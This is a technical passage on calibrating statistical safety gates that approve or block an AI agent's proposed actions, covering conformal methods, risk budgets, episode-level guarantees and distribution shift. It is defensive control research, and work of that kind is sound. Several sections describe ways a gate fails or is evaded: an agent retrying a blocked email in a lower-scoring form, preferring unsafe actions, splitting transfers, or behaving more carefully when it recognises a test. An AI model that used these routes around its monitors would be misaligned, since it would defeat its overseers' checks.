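Labelling every candidate in each step takes a lot of work, since 500 steps with 20 candidates each contain 10,000 actions. A reviewer can save effort by starting with the lowest-scoring candidate in each step and stopping at the first unsafe one, because candidates with higher scores don't affect the threshold. The guarantee also requires the agent to generate candidates the same way during calibration and deployment. If it offers 50 candidates in deployment instead of 20, each step has more chances to include an unsafe action with a low score.

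Like the joint harm rate, this bound averages over all steps, including those with no unsafe candidate. If only 4% of steps have one, the gate can meet a 1% target while permitting an unsafe action in a quarter of those steps. An operator who wants a bound for just those steps can calibrate on them alone.

### Testing each action separately

An operator may have labels for single proposals but not for whole steps. In that case, the gate can test each candidate against the hypothesis that it is unsafe, and permit it only if the calibration set provides enough evidence against this. With n unsafe calibration cases, the p-value of candidate j, whose score is s_j, is

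p_j = (1 + number of unsafe calibration cases with a score at or below s_j) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 999 unsafe calibration cases score at least as low as the candidate, the candidate's p-value, p_j, is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. If an unsafe candidate is exchangeable with the calibration cases, the probability that its p-value is t or less is at most t. This follows from the same rank argument used to set the threshold for a single action.

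With 20 candidates and a total error of 1%, the Bonferroni correction allows each test an error of 0.05%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 1,999 for any candidate to pass. At 40 unsafe proposals a month, the firm would need more than four years to collect that many. Even then, the gate would permit only candidates that score below all 1,999.

Holm's correction is somewhat less strict. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the first with α/20, the second with α/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff. It never permits fewer actions than Bonferroni, but the lowest p-value still has to pass at α/20, so the minimum is still 1,999 cases. With exactly 1,999, p-values are multiples of 0.0005, and the two corrections can first differ at the eleventh candidate, where Holm's cutoff reaches 0.001. Holm's correction also requires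 unsafe candidates to resemble the calibration cases however many other candidates at the same step are unsafe.

Jin and Candès ran into the same limit when they tried Bonferroni on the HIV data. They had to reduce the test set to 1,000 molecules because, with a larger set, the cutoff would have fallen below the smallest p-value their calibration set could produce.

### Conformal selection

Jin and Candès propose bounding the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong selections. For a gate, this is the expected share of permitted actions that are unsafe, where the share counts as zero if the gate permits none.

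Applied to a gate, the version they recommend for yes-or-no labels uses the same numerator as the formula above, but n counts all calibration cases, safe and unsafe. Such a p-value limits the chance that a candidate is both unsafe and has a p-value of t or less. (The Bonferroni correction would then need only 1,999 cases of either kind, or two months of the firm's log, but its bound would depend on how common unsafe candidates are.)

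The gate then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For m candidates and a target q, it finds the largest k for which at least k candidates have p-values of at most qk/m, and permits those candidates. With 20 candidates and a 1% target, the cutoff is 0.0005 × k, so it loosens as more candidates qualify. With 500 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, so the gate permits either nothing or at least four actions. For the gate to permit any action, at least four candidates must score below every unsafe calibration case, or at least eight must score below all but one, and so on.

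On the HIV data, this procedure kept the share of wrong selections close to the target and found far more active molecules than Bonferroni. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because it limits only the average share of unsafe actions. If one step in five produces a set of 20 actions, one of them unsafe, and the other sets are entirely safe, the average unsafe share is 1%. An agent that chooses at random from these sets takes an unsafe action in 1% of steps, but one that prefers unsafe actions takes one in 20% of steps.

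| Method | What it keeps at or below 1% | Smallest calibration set for 20 candidates | Highest possible harm rate if the agent prefers unsafe actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any-unsafe loss | chance of any unsafe action in the set | 99 steps | 1% |
| Bonferroni or Holm, unsafe cases only | chance of any unsafe action in the set | 1,999 unsafe proposals | 1% |
| Conformal selection | expected unsafe share of the set | 99 proposals, if all 20 candidates qualify | 20% |

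Conformal selection also assumes that the calibration scores and the score of the candidate under test are exchangeable even once the other candidates' scores are known. Candidates from a single step may violate this assumption. Twenty plans for the same request have much in common, so if 19 look risky, the twentieth probably is too. The more cautious Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence between p-values, but with 20 candidates it divides the target false discovery rate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6.

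The method is better suited to a queue of unrelated proposals, such as 200 emails waiting to go out overnight. The gate sends every email it permits, so the agent can't favour unsafe ones, and the unsafe share of the permitted set is also the unsafe share of the emails sent. During an attack the queue might contain few safe emails, and Fisch and colleagues warn that controlling the false discovery rate often produces empty sets when there are few right answers.

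### Growing a safe set by exploration

The methods so far need labelled examples of unsafe actions. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead starts from a few settings known to be safe and expands from there. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the general procedure, in which an unknown function gives each setting a safety value that must stay above a limit h. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This statistical model gives a range of plausible safety values at every setting. The algorithm also assumes a Lipschitz constant L, the most the safety value can change per unit of distance between settings. A new setting joins the safe set if its value would stay above h even with the steepest drop L allows from a setting already in the set. The algorithm then tries a setting that either may be the best or could enlarge the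 safe set.

Suppose the firm's assistant wants to send payment reminders faster, but the mail provider gives the firm a reputation score that must not fall below 80. At 10 reminders an hour, the lower end of the plausible range for the score is 92. If each extra reminder per hour lowers the score by at most 2 points, sending up to 16 an hour is safe. The assistant tries 16 and finds that the score is at least 90 at that rate, which raises the safe limit to 21 an hour.

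*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries is safe. The proof assumes that L is correct, that the measurement noise is well behaved and that the function meets a further smoothness condition tied to the Gaussian process. If the provider suspends any account that sends more than 18 reminders an hour, the assumption about L is false and trying 21 gets the account suspended. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 algorithms, lists how to estimate an unknown L as an open question. Some variants don't use L, but they still depend on the Gaussian process's smoothness assumptions.

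Most agent actions have no suitable measure of distance. Two email addresses that differ by one letter may belong to the bookkeeper and a stranger. SafeOpt is therefore more useful for numerical limits, such as sending rates or transfer sizes, than for choosing between written actions.

### Choosing for the worst case

A prediction set can also contain possible states of the world instead of actions. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study how a cautious decision-maker should use such a set. Their rule is to find the lowest utility each action could have over the states in the set and take the action for which this value is highest. Suppose the assistant isn't sure who owns the new email address, and the firm assigns these utilities:

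| Action | Address is the bookkeeper's | Address is someone else's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the whole spreadsheet | 10 | 0 |
| Send it without the last sheet | 8 | 5 |
| Ask the user first | 6 | 6 |

If the set contains only the state "the bookkeeper's", the assistant sends the whole spreadsheet. If it contains both states, the assistant asks, because asking has a worst-case utility of 6 and the other two actions have 0 and 5. An agent that maximised expected utility and was 90% sure the address was the bookkeeper's would send the whole spreadsheet, which has an expected utility of 9.0.

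Whenever the true state is in the set, the actual utility is at least the worst-case value. With 95% coverage, this happens at least 95% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker knows only the set and its coverage, no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee, as long as the error rate is below 50%. They also prove that using a set designed around the utilities loses nothing compared with knowing the full distribution, and they give an algorithm that calibrates such sets on exchangeable data. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) notes that any set with the required coverage gives a valid guarantee, but a better-designed one guarantees a higher utility.

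*SafeCommit* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety. It keeps a set of possible worlds and lets the agent take only actions that are safe in every one of them. If the set contains the true world with probability at least 1 − α, then with at least that probability, every permitted action is safe. The same set of worlds is used to check all the candidate actions, so no Bonferroni correction is needed, however many there are. A gate can also allow only actions that are permitted in every operating regime. However, the guarantee holds only if the gate correctly identifies which actions are safe in each world. If there is also a probability β that the true world was never among those considered, the bound on the probability of permitting an unsafe action rises from α to α + β.

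These guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average across all cases, so errors can concentrate in one action. Suppose the guarantee allows errors in 5% of cases, and the assistant sends the whole spreadsheet in 10% of cases. All the errors could occur when it sends the whole spreadsheet, in which case half of those emails would go wrong. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action taken. The gate may then need larger prediction sets or have to use a default action, such as asking the user, more often.

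### When the set is empty

A gate that permits no actions satisfies any guarantee that all permitted actions are safe, and sometimes this is the right result. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests agents on pairs of similar scenarios. In the first scenario, some action fulfils the request and avoids the risk, while in the second, no action does both. Permitting nothing is correct in the second scenario but blocks useful work in the first, so an operator needs to know how often each case occurs.

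Ray shows that blocking is always a safe default for the kind of policy a gate can enforce exactly, but his model covers only external effects, not delays or retries. If the firm's tax payment is due at midnight, doing nothing also causes harm. An operator can include "wait" and "ask the user" among the candidate actions and label them like any other, so that calibration accounts for the harm from delay.

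A gate can also ask the agent for new candidates. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) generates tool calls until one complies with its rules. If none complies within a fixed number of attempts, it returns an error listing possible reasons. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives feedback on a flagged action and either refuses the request or revises the action, which is then checked again.

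When a gate relies on a fallible judge, each new attempt is another chance to permit an unsafe action. If the gate has at most a 1% chance of permitting any unsafe action in a set of 20 candidates, the chance over five rounds of 20 can be as high as 5%. The operator can divide the allowed error probability among the rounds, or treat all the rounds as one calibration case and count a loss if the gate permits an unsafe action in any of them.

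A gate should handle an empty prediction set separately from an empty permitted set. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) covers cases where the outcome depends on the action, and gives each action its own set of likely outcomes. By convention, an action whose set is empty receives the maximum utility. Without a further check, a gate using this convention would rank an action with no predicted outcome above all the others, so it should block or escalate such actions.

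## Does the guarantee survive a long run of actions?

An episode is one complete run of the agent on a task and can contain dozens of actions. If a gate has a 1% chance of permitting an unsafe action at each step, its chance of permitting at least one over 50 steps can be as high as 50%, and is 39.5% if the errors are independent. Operators usually care about the whole episode, because an email sent to the wrong person does harm even if the other 49 actions are safe. Here, an episode is unsafe if the gate permits at least one unsafe action during it.

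### Dividing the allowed error among the steps

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). An operator can therefore keep unsafe episodes below 5% over 50 actions by holding each step's risk to 5%/50, or 0.1%. Ray proves that a gate calibrated by conformal risk control to a miss rate of 0.1% meets the 5% target on average over calibration sets, even if errors at different steps depend on one another.

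Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 unsafe calibration cases, since 1/(n + 1) must be at most 0.001. At 40 unsafe proposals a month, the building firm would need about 25 months to collect them.

The union bound is nearly tight if errors are independent. In Ray's simulation of 20-step episodes with a 5% target, 4.9% of episodes were unsafe. The bound is looser if errors cluster, as they may when several actions attach the same spreadsheet.

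The firm's 0.1% target is strict mostly because it allows for all 50 proposals in an episode being unsafe. If only 4% are unsafe, an episode contains two on average, and a miss rate of 2.5% is enough to keep unsafe episodes below 5%. Calibrating to that rate takes 39 unsafe cases, and the firm has 40. But if an attack raises the unsafe share to 20%, the average rises to ten per episode and the bound on unsafe episodes rises to 25%. The 0.1% target covers any number of unsafe proposals among the 50, provided they are of the same kind as those in the calibration set.

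### Calibrating on whole episodes

Ray also proves a version without the factor of 50 that treats each episode as one calibration case. It applies the any-unsafe loss from the previous section to a sequence of actions instead of a set of candidates, so for each logged episode the operator records the lowest score the judge gave to any unsafe action.

With a 5% target, the minimum is 19 episodes, for which λ is the lowest recorded score. With 200 episodes the gate can fail on 9 of them, so λ is the tenth-lowest recorded score. (A guarantee with 95% confidence needs at least 59 episodes.)

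Nineteen episodes of 50 actions contain 950 proposals, while the firm would have to label about 25,000 proposals to find 999 unsafe ones. Using whole episodes takes much less data because they reflect how often unsafe proposals occur and how the judge's errors cluster. The guarantee therefore depends on both staying the same.

| | Per-step calibration | Whole-episode calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
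| Smallest calibration set for 5% over 50 steps | 999 unsafe proposals | 19 episodes |
| What must be exchangeable | unsafe proposals | complete episodes |
| If unsafe proposals of the same kind become more common | still valid | may fail |
| If episodes become longer | valid up to 50 steps | may fail |

### Scoring the run as a whole

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gates whole runs of agents that look up documents, call tools and then give an answer. It combines the scores from a run into one number and uses a calibrated threshold on that number to accept or reject the run.

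Each step receives a risk score between 0 and 1 while the agent is running. For a document search, the score could be one minus the search tool's confidence, and for a tool call it could be an error flag. A formula called noisy-or combines the scores s₁ to s_T of a run with T steps:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_T).

Suppose the firm's assistant looks up the bookkeeper's address (0.1), opens the spreadsheet (0.05) and drafts the email (0.2). The run scores 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.32. The combined score is never below the highest step score, so one very risky step is enough for the gate to reject a run. In a plain average over 50 steps, the same step would barely change the score. However, noisy-or penalises length. A run of 50 steps that each score 0.05 has a combined score of 0.92, so a gate may reject long runs that are harmless.

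After each calibration run, a reviewer or an automatic check decides which steps failed, and the run counts as failed if any step did. The accepted-run loss is 1 if the gate accepts a failed run and 0 otherwise. This loss is monotone, so the operator can set the threshold by conformal risk control. Opoku and Banahene prove that if complete runs are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next run is at most α. Steps within a run can still depend on one another in any way, as when a bad search leads to a bad tool call.

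This loss doesn't count anything that happened before the gate rejected a run. If the assistant sends an email at step 3 and the gate rejects the run at step 10, the loss is 0 even though the email was already sent. That doesn't matter if the agent's only output is its final answer. If its actions take effect along the way, the operator needs a loss like Ray's, which counts every unsafe action the gate permits.

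### What a check of the final answer misses

An operator could instead label and check only the final answer. Opoku and Banahene show what this leaves out. Let A be 1 if the gate accepts the run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. A run fails if U or V is 1, which we can write as V + (1 − V)U. Multiplying by A and taking averages gives

accepted failures = E[AV] + E[A(1 − V)U].

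Calibrating on final answers bounds only E[AV], the share of runs that the gate accepts with a visibly wrong answer. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the gate accepts 20 with a visibly wrong answer and another 60 whose answer looks fine but rests on an out-of-date price list. The measured risk is 2%, but the true risk is 8%.

The identity concerns the labels more than the scores. Conformal risk control works with any score, so a gate that scores only the final answer can still have a valid guarantee if the operator calibrates it against failures anywhere in the run. It will probably reject more good runs, because its score contains less information about the earlier steps.

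Opoku and Banahene tested the method on a working agent loop that did not use a language model. For each question, based on SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the program retrieved a passage, called a counting tool if necessary, checked whether the passage supported the answer, and then answered or handed the case over. In the second half of the test, they made retrieval worse, added misleading passages and included more tasks that needed the tool. The target for accepted failures was 8%.

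| Calibration method | Accepted failures after the change |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 35.5% |
| Prompt and retrieval only | 14.5% |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | 22.9% |
| Full ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% |

Scoring the whole run with a fixed threshold missed the target and did worse than checking retrieval alone. The full method also gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones, and becomes stricter when few do. The theorem for exchangeable runs doesn't cover the 5.5% result, because the test conditions were deliberately changed.

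The full method intervened in 86.4% of the harder tasks and accepted the other 13.6%. Accepted failures made up 5.5% of all runs, so the joint rate met its target, but the selective risk was very high because about 40% of accepted runs had failed. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of these tasks, so at most 8.6% of runs could have succeeded, and the method accepted at least 94% of those. The high intervention rate was therefore mostly due to the difficulty of the test, not excessive caution.

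### When blocking changes the next proposal

Whole-episode calibration usually uses logs of agents running without a gate. Suppose that in these logs the firm's assistant sometimes emails the spreadsheet with the home addresses, the judge scores the email 0.9, and the task then ends. The operator sets λ at 0.9. In deployment the gate blocks the email, so the assistant pastes the addresses into the body of a new one, which the judge scores 0.3 and the gate permits. The logs contain no such email, because without a gate the assistant never had to try again.

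Per-step calibration also fails in this case, because the second email is a kind of unsafe proposal that the calibration set does not contain. The guarantee would still hold if the assistant only made more unsafe proposals of the kinds in the calibration set, up to the planned 50 steps.

Ray proves with a two-step example that no amount of ungated data can solve the problem in general. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so it provides no information. The first proposal is unsafe with probability q. If the gate permits it, the second proposal is always safe. If the gate blocks it, the second proposal is safe in system A but unsafe with probability p in system B.

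Ungated runs of the two systems look identical, and so do the judge's error rates. To rule out unsafe actions, a gate must block the first proposal in both systems. In A it can then permit the second, so the expected number of safe proposals it blocks is 1 − q. In B it must block the second as well, which raises the number to (1 − q) + (1 − p). With q = 4% and p = 50%, that is 0.96 for A and 1.46 for B. An analyst with only ungated logs and judge scores can't tell A from B, so can't estimate how many safe proposals the gate must block to rule out unsafe actions. The effect also occurs with real models. When Ray reran an agent with a gate in place, some attacks succeeded only in the gated runs.

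### Modelling the agent's response

The alternative is to model how the agent responds to each decision. Ray assumes a finite set of states, each describing the environment, the agent's memory and whether an unsafe action has already occurred. The model must also give the probability of each next state and proposal after a permit and after a block. During the episode, the gate updates its estimate of how likely each state is to be the current one. Finding the gate with the fewest unnecessary blocks for a given risk is then a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely.

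The resulting rule weighs the current proposal against what a block would lead to. Let p now be the probability that the current proposal is unsafe, κ the penalty for permitting an unsafe action, and w the cost of blocking a safe one. Let Γ be how much more the rest of the episode is expected to cost after a block than after a permit, penalties included. The gate blocks when

κp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

If blocking has no effect on later costs, Γ is 0 and the rule reduces to an ordinary threshold on p. If the agent tends to respond to a block with a worse action, Γ is positive and the gate blocks only at a higher p.

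Ray works through a small example in which a permit ends the episode and a block leads to one retry. The first proposal scores high 40% of the time and low otherwise. High-scoring first proposals are unsafe 80% of the time, and low-scoring ones 20%. Retries all have the same low score, but they are unsafe 60% of the time after a high-scoring proposal and 2% of the time after a low-scoring one.

With a 5% limit on unsafe episodes, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 safe proposals per episode. It always blocks high-scoring proposals and their retries. For low-scoring proposals, it permits the first attempt in about 35% of episodes, and otherwise blocks it and permits the retry. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86 safe proposals, and one that uses the same threshold at both steps blocks 1.14. Most of the gates described so far use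 one threshold throughout, so they may be blocking many more safe proposals than necessary.

A language-model agent has no such short list of states, and Ray does not estimate this kind of model for a real agent. An operator who only wants to certify one gate doesn't need such a model. They can choose λ from old logs, run new episodes in a test system with the gate switched on, and apply the exact binomial bound. If 59 independent gated episodes contain no unsafe permitted action, the true rate of episodes with such an action is below 5% with 95% confidence. The result holds only for that threshold and that agent, because another threshold would block different proposals and lead to different retries.

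### When ungated logs are enough

Whole-episode calibration on ungated logs remains valid if the first block ends the run. Until that block, the gate has permitted every action, so the agent has behaved as it would have without a gate. Any unsafe action the gate permits would therefore also appear in the ungated run, with the same score below λ. The gated loss can't exceed the loss used for calibration, and it may be lower because the ungated run can continue past the block and include more unsafe actions with scores below λ.

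The same argument works if a person takes over after the first block, or if the agent can then take only actions that are certain to be safe. It also works if the agent commits to its full list of actions in advance, since a block then can't change later proposals. In each case the agent must not behave differently because it knows about the gate. The user can also reintroduce the problem by rewording the request after a stopped run, because the new episode is unlike those in the logs.

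Ending an episode at the first block would stop many harmless episodes, because the chance of at least one false block grows with the number of steps, just as the chance of a miss does. With a false-block rate of 1% per step and independent errors, the gate would stop 39.5% of harmless 50-step episodes. At the 27.7% rate in the firm's log, it would stop almost all of them.

### Learning when to stop a run

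A gate that ends runs should therefore avoid acting on a single doubtful step. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accumulates evidence over many steps before stopping a run. The method is mainly meant to save computing costs by stopping runs that will fail at their task, but it could also apply to safety labels.

The method starts from yes-or-no conditions, such as "this tool call failed" or "the agent has already tried this action". A search algorithm joins conditions with "and" to form rules, and combines the rules into a monitor that fires at any step where at least one rule is satisfied. The algorithm searches for a monitor that fires at a small share of steps in runs that needed no intervention and at a large share in runs that did. Because the rules are short lists of conditions, an operator can see why the monitor fired.

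A running score starts at 1. In the paper's test, each step where the monitor fires multiplies the score by about 1.07, and each quiet step multiplies it by about 0.77. The score does not grow on average if the monitor fires with a probability of at most 78% at each step. The method stops the run when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 73 firings. Each quiet step cancels about four firings. The score is a form of e-process, a running measure of evidence that an operator can check at any time without increasing the error probability.

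Chen and colleagues prove high-probability bounds on the errors of stopping the next run unnecessarily and failing to stop it when necessary. They use the same runs to learn the rules and to set the reference rate of 78%, which would normally invalidate a guarantee. They avoid needing separate data by assuming that runs are exchangeable within each class and that leaving one run out of the training data rarely changes the monitor's behaviour much.

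The labels describe how each run would have ended without intervention. This causes no feedback problem for the bounds, because the bounds concern only whether the method intervenes at all, which depends on what happens before the first intervention. But if the method intervenes by helping the agent instead of stopping it, the logs don't show whether the help works.

In the test, a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, attempted 300 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Chen and colleagues used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 evaluation runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. This saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text the model reads and writes).

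The monitor unnecessarily stopped 13.6% of successful runs, but there were only 22 of them, so the 95% interval is roughly 3% to 35%. Because the training data included only 34 successful runs, the formula in *Learn then Bet* would give a proven limit of about 35% at 90% confidence even if the learned rules were perfectly stable. The monitor would also be too weak as a safety gate, since it missed 70% of the runs it was meant to stop.

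### Spending a risk budget

Dividing a 5% allowance equally among 50 steps gives a file search as much of it as a bank transfer. A risk-budget gate instead divides it according to the risk of each action. Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026) borrows this idea from insurance in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*. The gate assigns each action an upper bound on how much risk it adds compared with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. If the bound fits within the remaining budget, the gate permits the action and subtracts the bound from the budget. Otherwise, it blocks the action, carries out the safe default or asks a person.

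Suppose each action has an upper bound on its probability of harm, and the firm allows these bounds to total at most 5% per episode. The assistant could search files at 0%, send ten routine emails at 0.1% each and make two transfers at 2% each, for a total of exactly 5%. Another email or transfer would then need approval.

If all the risk estimates are valid upper bounds, the total risk of the permitted actions can't exceed the budget, because the sum of their estimates doesn't. If the estimates are all valid simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. The number of actions doesn't appear in the result, but more actions make the condition harder to meet, since one underestimate among hundreds is enough to violate it.

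Feedback makes this condition even harder to meet. Chen warns that ordinary conformal calibration generally fails to provide valid risk estimates when the agent's choices depend on those estimates. An agent that responds to a refusal by looking for an action the gate will allow will tend to find the actions whose risk the gate has underestimated.

An agent could also try to split a large action into smaller ones, such as five transfers of £100 instead of one of £500. Chen prevents this by setting each transfer's price to the price of the new running total minus the price of the old one, so the five prices add up to the price of the single transfer. This protection applies only within the account, period and type of action that the total covers. The total may restart from zero if the agent opens a new session or works through a second agent.

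Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a companion paper, applies such a gate in four settings, including database changes and customer refunds. The budget needed to release half of the agent's authority to act differed by a factor of 22 between settings, so a budget that suits one task may block nearly everything in another. Two of the settings use recorded histories, in which a refusal can't change what the agent does next. In a live test on a database, three language models proposed actions through the same gate. With a low budget, the gate prevented losses for all three, but the models differed in how many priced actions they proposed after the first refusal.

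## What does distribution shift do to the guarantee?

The guarantees described so far assume that deployment cases are exchangeable with calibration cases. If they differ in distribution, a gate calibrated to a 1% error rate may have a true rate of 5% or 50%, and the calibration data will not show it. How much the error rate can rise depends on what changed.

### Three ways deployment can change

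Under covariate shift, the mix of proposals changes, but any given proposal is as likely to be unsafe as before. For example, the building firm takes on foreign clients, and half of its assistant's emails are now in Spanish.

Under label shift, the share of proposals that are unsafe changes, but safe and unsafe proposals each look the same as before. An attacker causes label shift by sending the assistant more of the same planted instructions.

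Under concept shift, the relation between action and harm changes. For example, when the payment tool switches from pence to pounds, the same proposal moves 100 times as much money.

In practice, these kinds of shift often occur together. If the payment tool switches to pounds in the same month that the foreign clients arrive, the firm faces both concept shift and covariate shift.

### When unsafe proposals become more common

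Suppose an operator calibrates a gate to a joint harm rate of 1% when 4% of proposals are unsafe. The joint harm rate is the unsafe share times the miss rate, so the gate can miss 25% of unsafe proposals and still meet its target. An attack then raises the unsafe share to 20%. If the new unsafe proposals resemble the old ones, the gate still misses 25% of them, and the joint harm rate rises to 5%.

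A bound on the miss rate still holds after this change if the operator calibrated on unsafe cases alone, since Ray requires exchangeability only among those cases. The operator can also use the miss rate to limit joint harm. To keep joint harm at or below 1% for any unsafe share up to 20%, the gate needs a miss rate of at most 5%, which takes at least 19 unsafe calibration cases. To keep it at or below 1% for any unsafe share at all, the gate needs a miss rate of at most 1%, which takes at least 99.

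Calibrating on unsafe cases gives no such protection against the other two shifts. A judge trained mostly on English may give unsafe Spanish emails lower scores, so more of them fall below λ. After the payment tool changes, some unsafe transfers get the same low scores the judge has always given harmless ones, and the calibration set contains no unsafe cases like them. An attacker who rewrites unsafe proposals to look harmless also breaks the guarantee, because the attack changes what unsafe proposals look like as well as how many there are.

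### How much a shift can cost

A general bound covers all three kinds of shift. For a loss between 0 and 1, moving from calibration to deployment raises the expected loss by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. If the distance is 0.02, a gate calibrated to an expected loss of at most 1% has an expected loss of at most 3% in deployment.

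Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short proof for coverage that also works for other losses. Averaged over calibration sets, the loss on a new case is a fixed function of that case, with values between 0 and 1. The average of such a function differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. Its average under the calibration distribution is at most α, so its average in deployment is at most α plus the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. The proof assumes that the new case is independent of the calibration set.

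In the attack example, the unsafe share rises from 4% to 20%, so the distance is 16 points. The bound allows a joint harm rate of 17%, while the actual rate is 5%. The bound is loose because it doesn't account for how well the gate blocks unsafe proposals. If the gate permitted everything, joint harm would rise by the full 16 points.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general version in which every calibration case can come from a different distribution. If the cases are independent, coverage falls by at most about twice their average distance from the new case. This bound suits gradual drift. If the oldest case in a log is 10 points away and the distance shrinks steadily to zero, the average is 5 points, so coverage falls by at most about 10 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues give another bound that adds the distances instead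 of averaging them. With 500 calibration cases, each 1 point away, it allows the expected loss to rise by 5, which is uninformative if the loss can't exceed 1.

Barber and colleagues also show that changes that don't affect the scores don't weaken the guarantee. For a gate, only the joint distribution of scores and labels matters. If the judge gives Spanish emails the same scores as equivalent English ones, switching to Spanish doesn't affect the guarantee.

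Even the total variation distance between scores can overstate the problem. Suppose an update makes the judge report 0.352 where it used to report 0.35. Most of the new scores never occurred in calibration, so the total variation distance is about 0.9, but almost the same share of unsafe proposals falls below any threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is small here because it measures only the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, a gate's expected miss rate exceeds its target by at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new scores of unsafe proposals. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives coverage bounds from Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances and gives an example where these bounds can guarantee 90% coverage but no setting of Barber and colleagues' total variation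 bounds can.

These are worst-case bounds, and a shift can also make a gate safer. Barber and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will raise or lower the error rate.

### What unlabelled data can't show

To compute the total variation distance, an operator would need to know how likely each labelled case is in both distributions. Nobody has these probabilities for emails or scripts, and Correia and Louizos say that estimating the distance without them is impractical. Labelled deployment cases would help, but an operator who had enough of them could recalibrate the gate instead.

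Unlabelled logs are much easier to collect. Correia and Louizos use them to bound the average loss of coverage over all possible targets, but warn that the bounds may be loose if nothing is known about the shift. A classifier scores every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. The same reasoning gives a very wide range for a gate. If the firm's gate permits 70% of proposals in an unlabelled month, its joint harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

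Unlabelled data can show that the mix of proposals or scores has changed, but not that the gate now makes more errors. Concept shift may leave no trace in such data. Suppose 80 of the 694 safe actions the gate permitted in the firm's monthly log were small transfers whose amounts the payment tool read as pence. If the tool had read them as pounds, all 80 would have been unsafe, and the joint harm rate would have been 8.6% instead of 0.6%. The proposals, scores and verdicts could be the same in both cases, along with any statistic computed from them, so a longer log wouldn't help. The tool's release notes would reveal the change, as would labels for a few recent transfers.

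### When the agent recognises a test

Operators often calibrate a gate in a test system, where unsafe actions do no real damage. This can itself cause distribution shift, because a language model may recognise the test, perhaps from invented names or a nearly empty mailbox, and behave more carefully than it would in deployment.

Suppose an agent recognises the test in 80% of runs. In those runs 1% of its proposals are unsafe, and 6% are unsafe in the other runs and in deployment. If every run has the same number of proposals, 2% of the calibration proposals are unsafe. If the gate misses the same share of unsafe proposals in the test and in deployment, the joint harm rate is still three times as high in deployment.

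The miss rate may also change. Of every 1,000 calibration proposals, 20 are unsafe, with 8 from runs in which the agent recognised the test and 12 from the other runs. If the 8 are mostly clumsy mistakes that the judge detects easily, and unsafe proposals in deployment are harder to detect, a threshold set on all 20 will be too loose.

Collecting more runs in the same test system doesn't solve distribution shift, because an agent that recognises every test leaves no record of how it behaves in deployment. The exact binomial bound on 59 gated episodes has the same weakness if those episodes take place in a test system. The actions an agent proposes during real work are better evidence. The operator could have a person approve each action until there are enough labelled cases, although an agent that knows about the approvals might again behave differently.

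### Reweighting the calibration set

An operator who knows how the mix of proposals has changed can adjust the calibration to account for it. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced weighted conformal prediction for covariate shift in 2019. The method weights each calibration case by its density ratio, which is how many times as likely the case is in deployment as in calibration.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to other monotone losses. Let w₁ to wₙ be the weights of the calibration cases, w the weight of the new case, and Lᵢ(λ) the loss on case i, which is at most 1. The operator chooses the loosest λ at which

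(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + w) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α.

With equal weights, this is ordinary conformal risk control. The proof uses the same symmetry argument, except that the probability of each of the n + 1 cases being the new one is now proportional to its weight.

Suppose emails to foreign clients made up 10% of the firm's proposals during calibration and make up 50% now. Each foreign case has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each domestic case has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With 50 foreign and 450 domestic calibration cases, the weights add up to 500. For a new foreign email and a 2% target, the weighted losses can total at most 0.02 × 505 − 5, or 5.1. The gate can therefore permit one unsafe foreign calibration case or nine unsafe domestic ones. Without weights, it could permit nine of either kind. The threshold is looser for a new domestic email because its weight is smaller.

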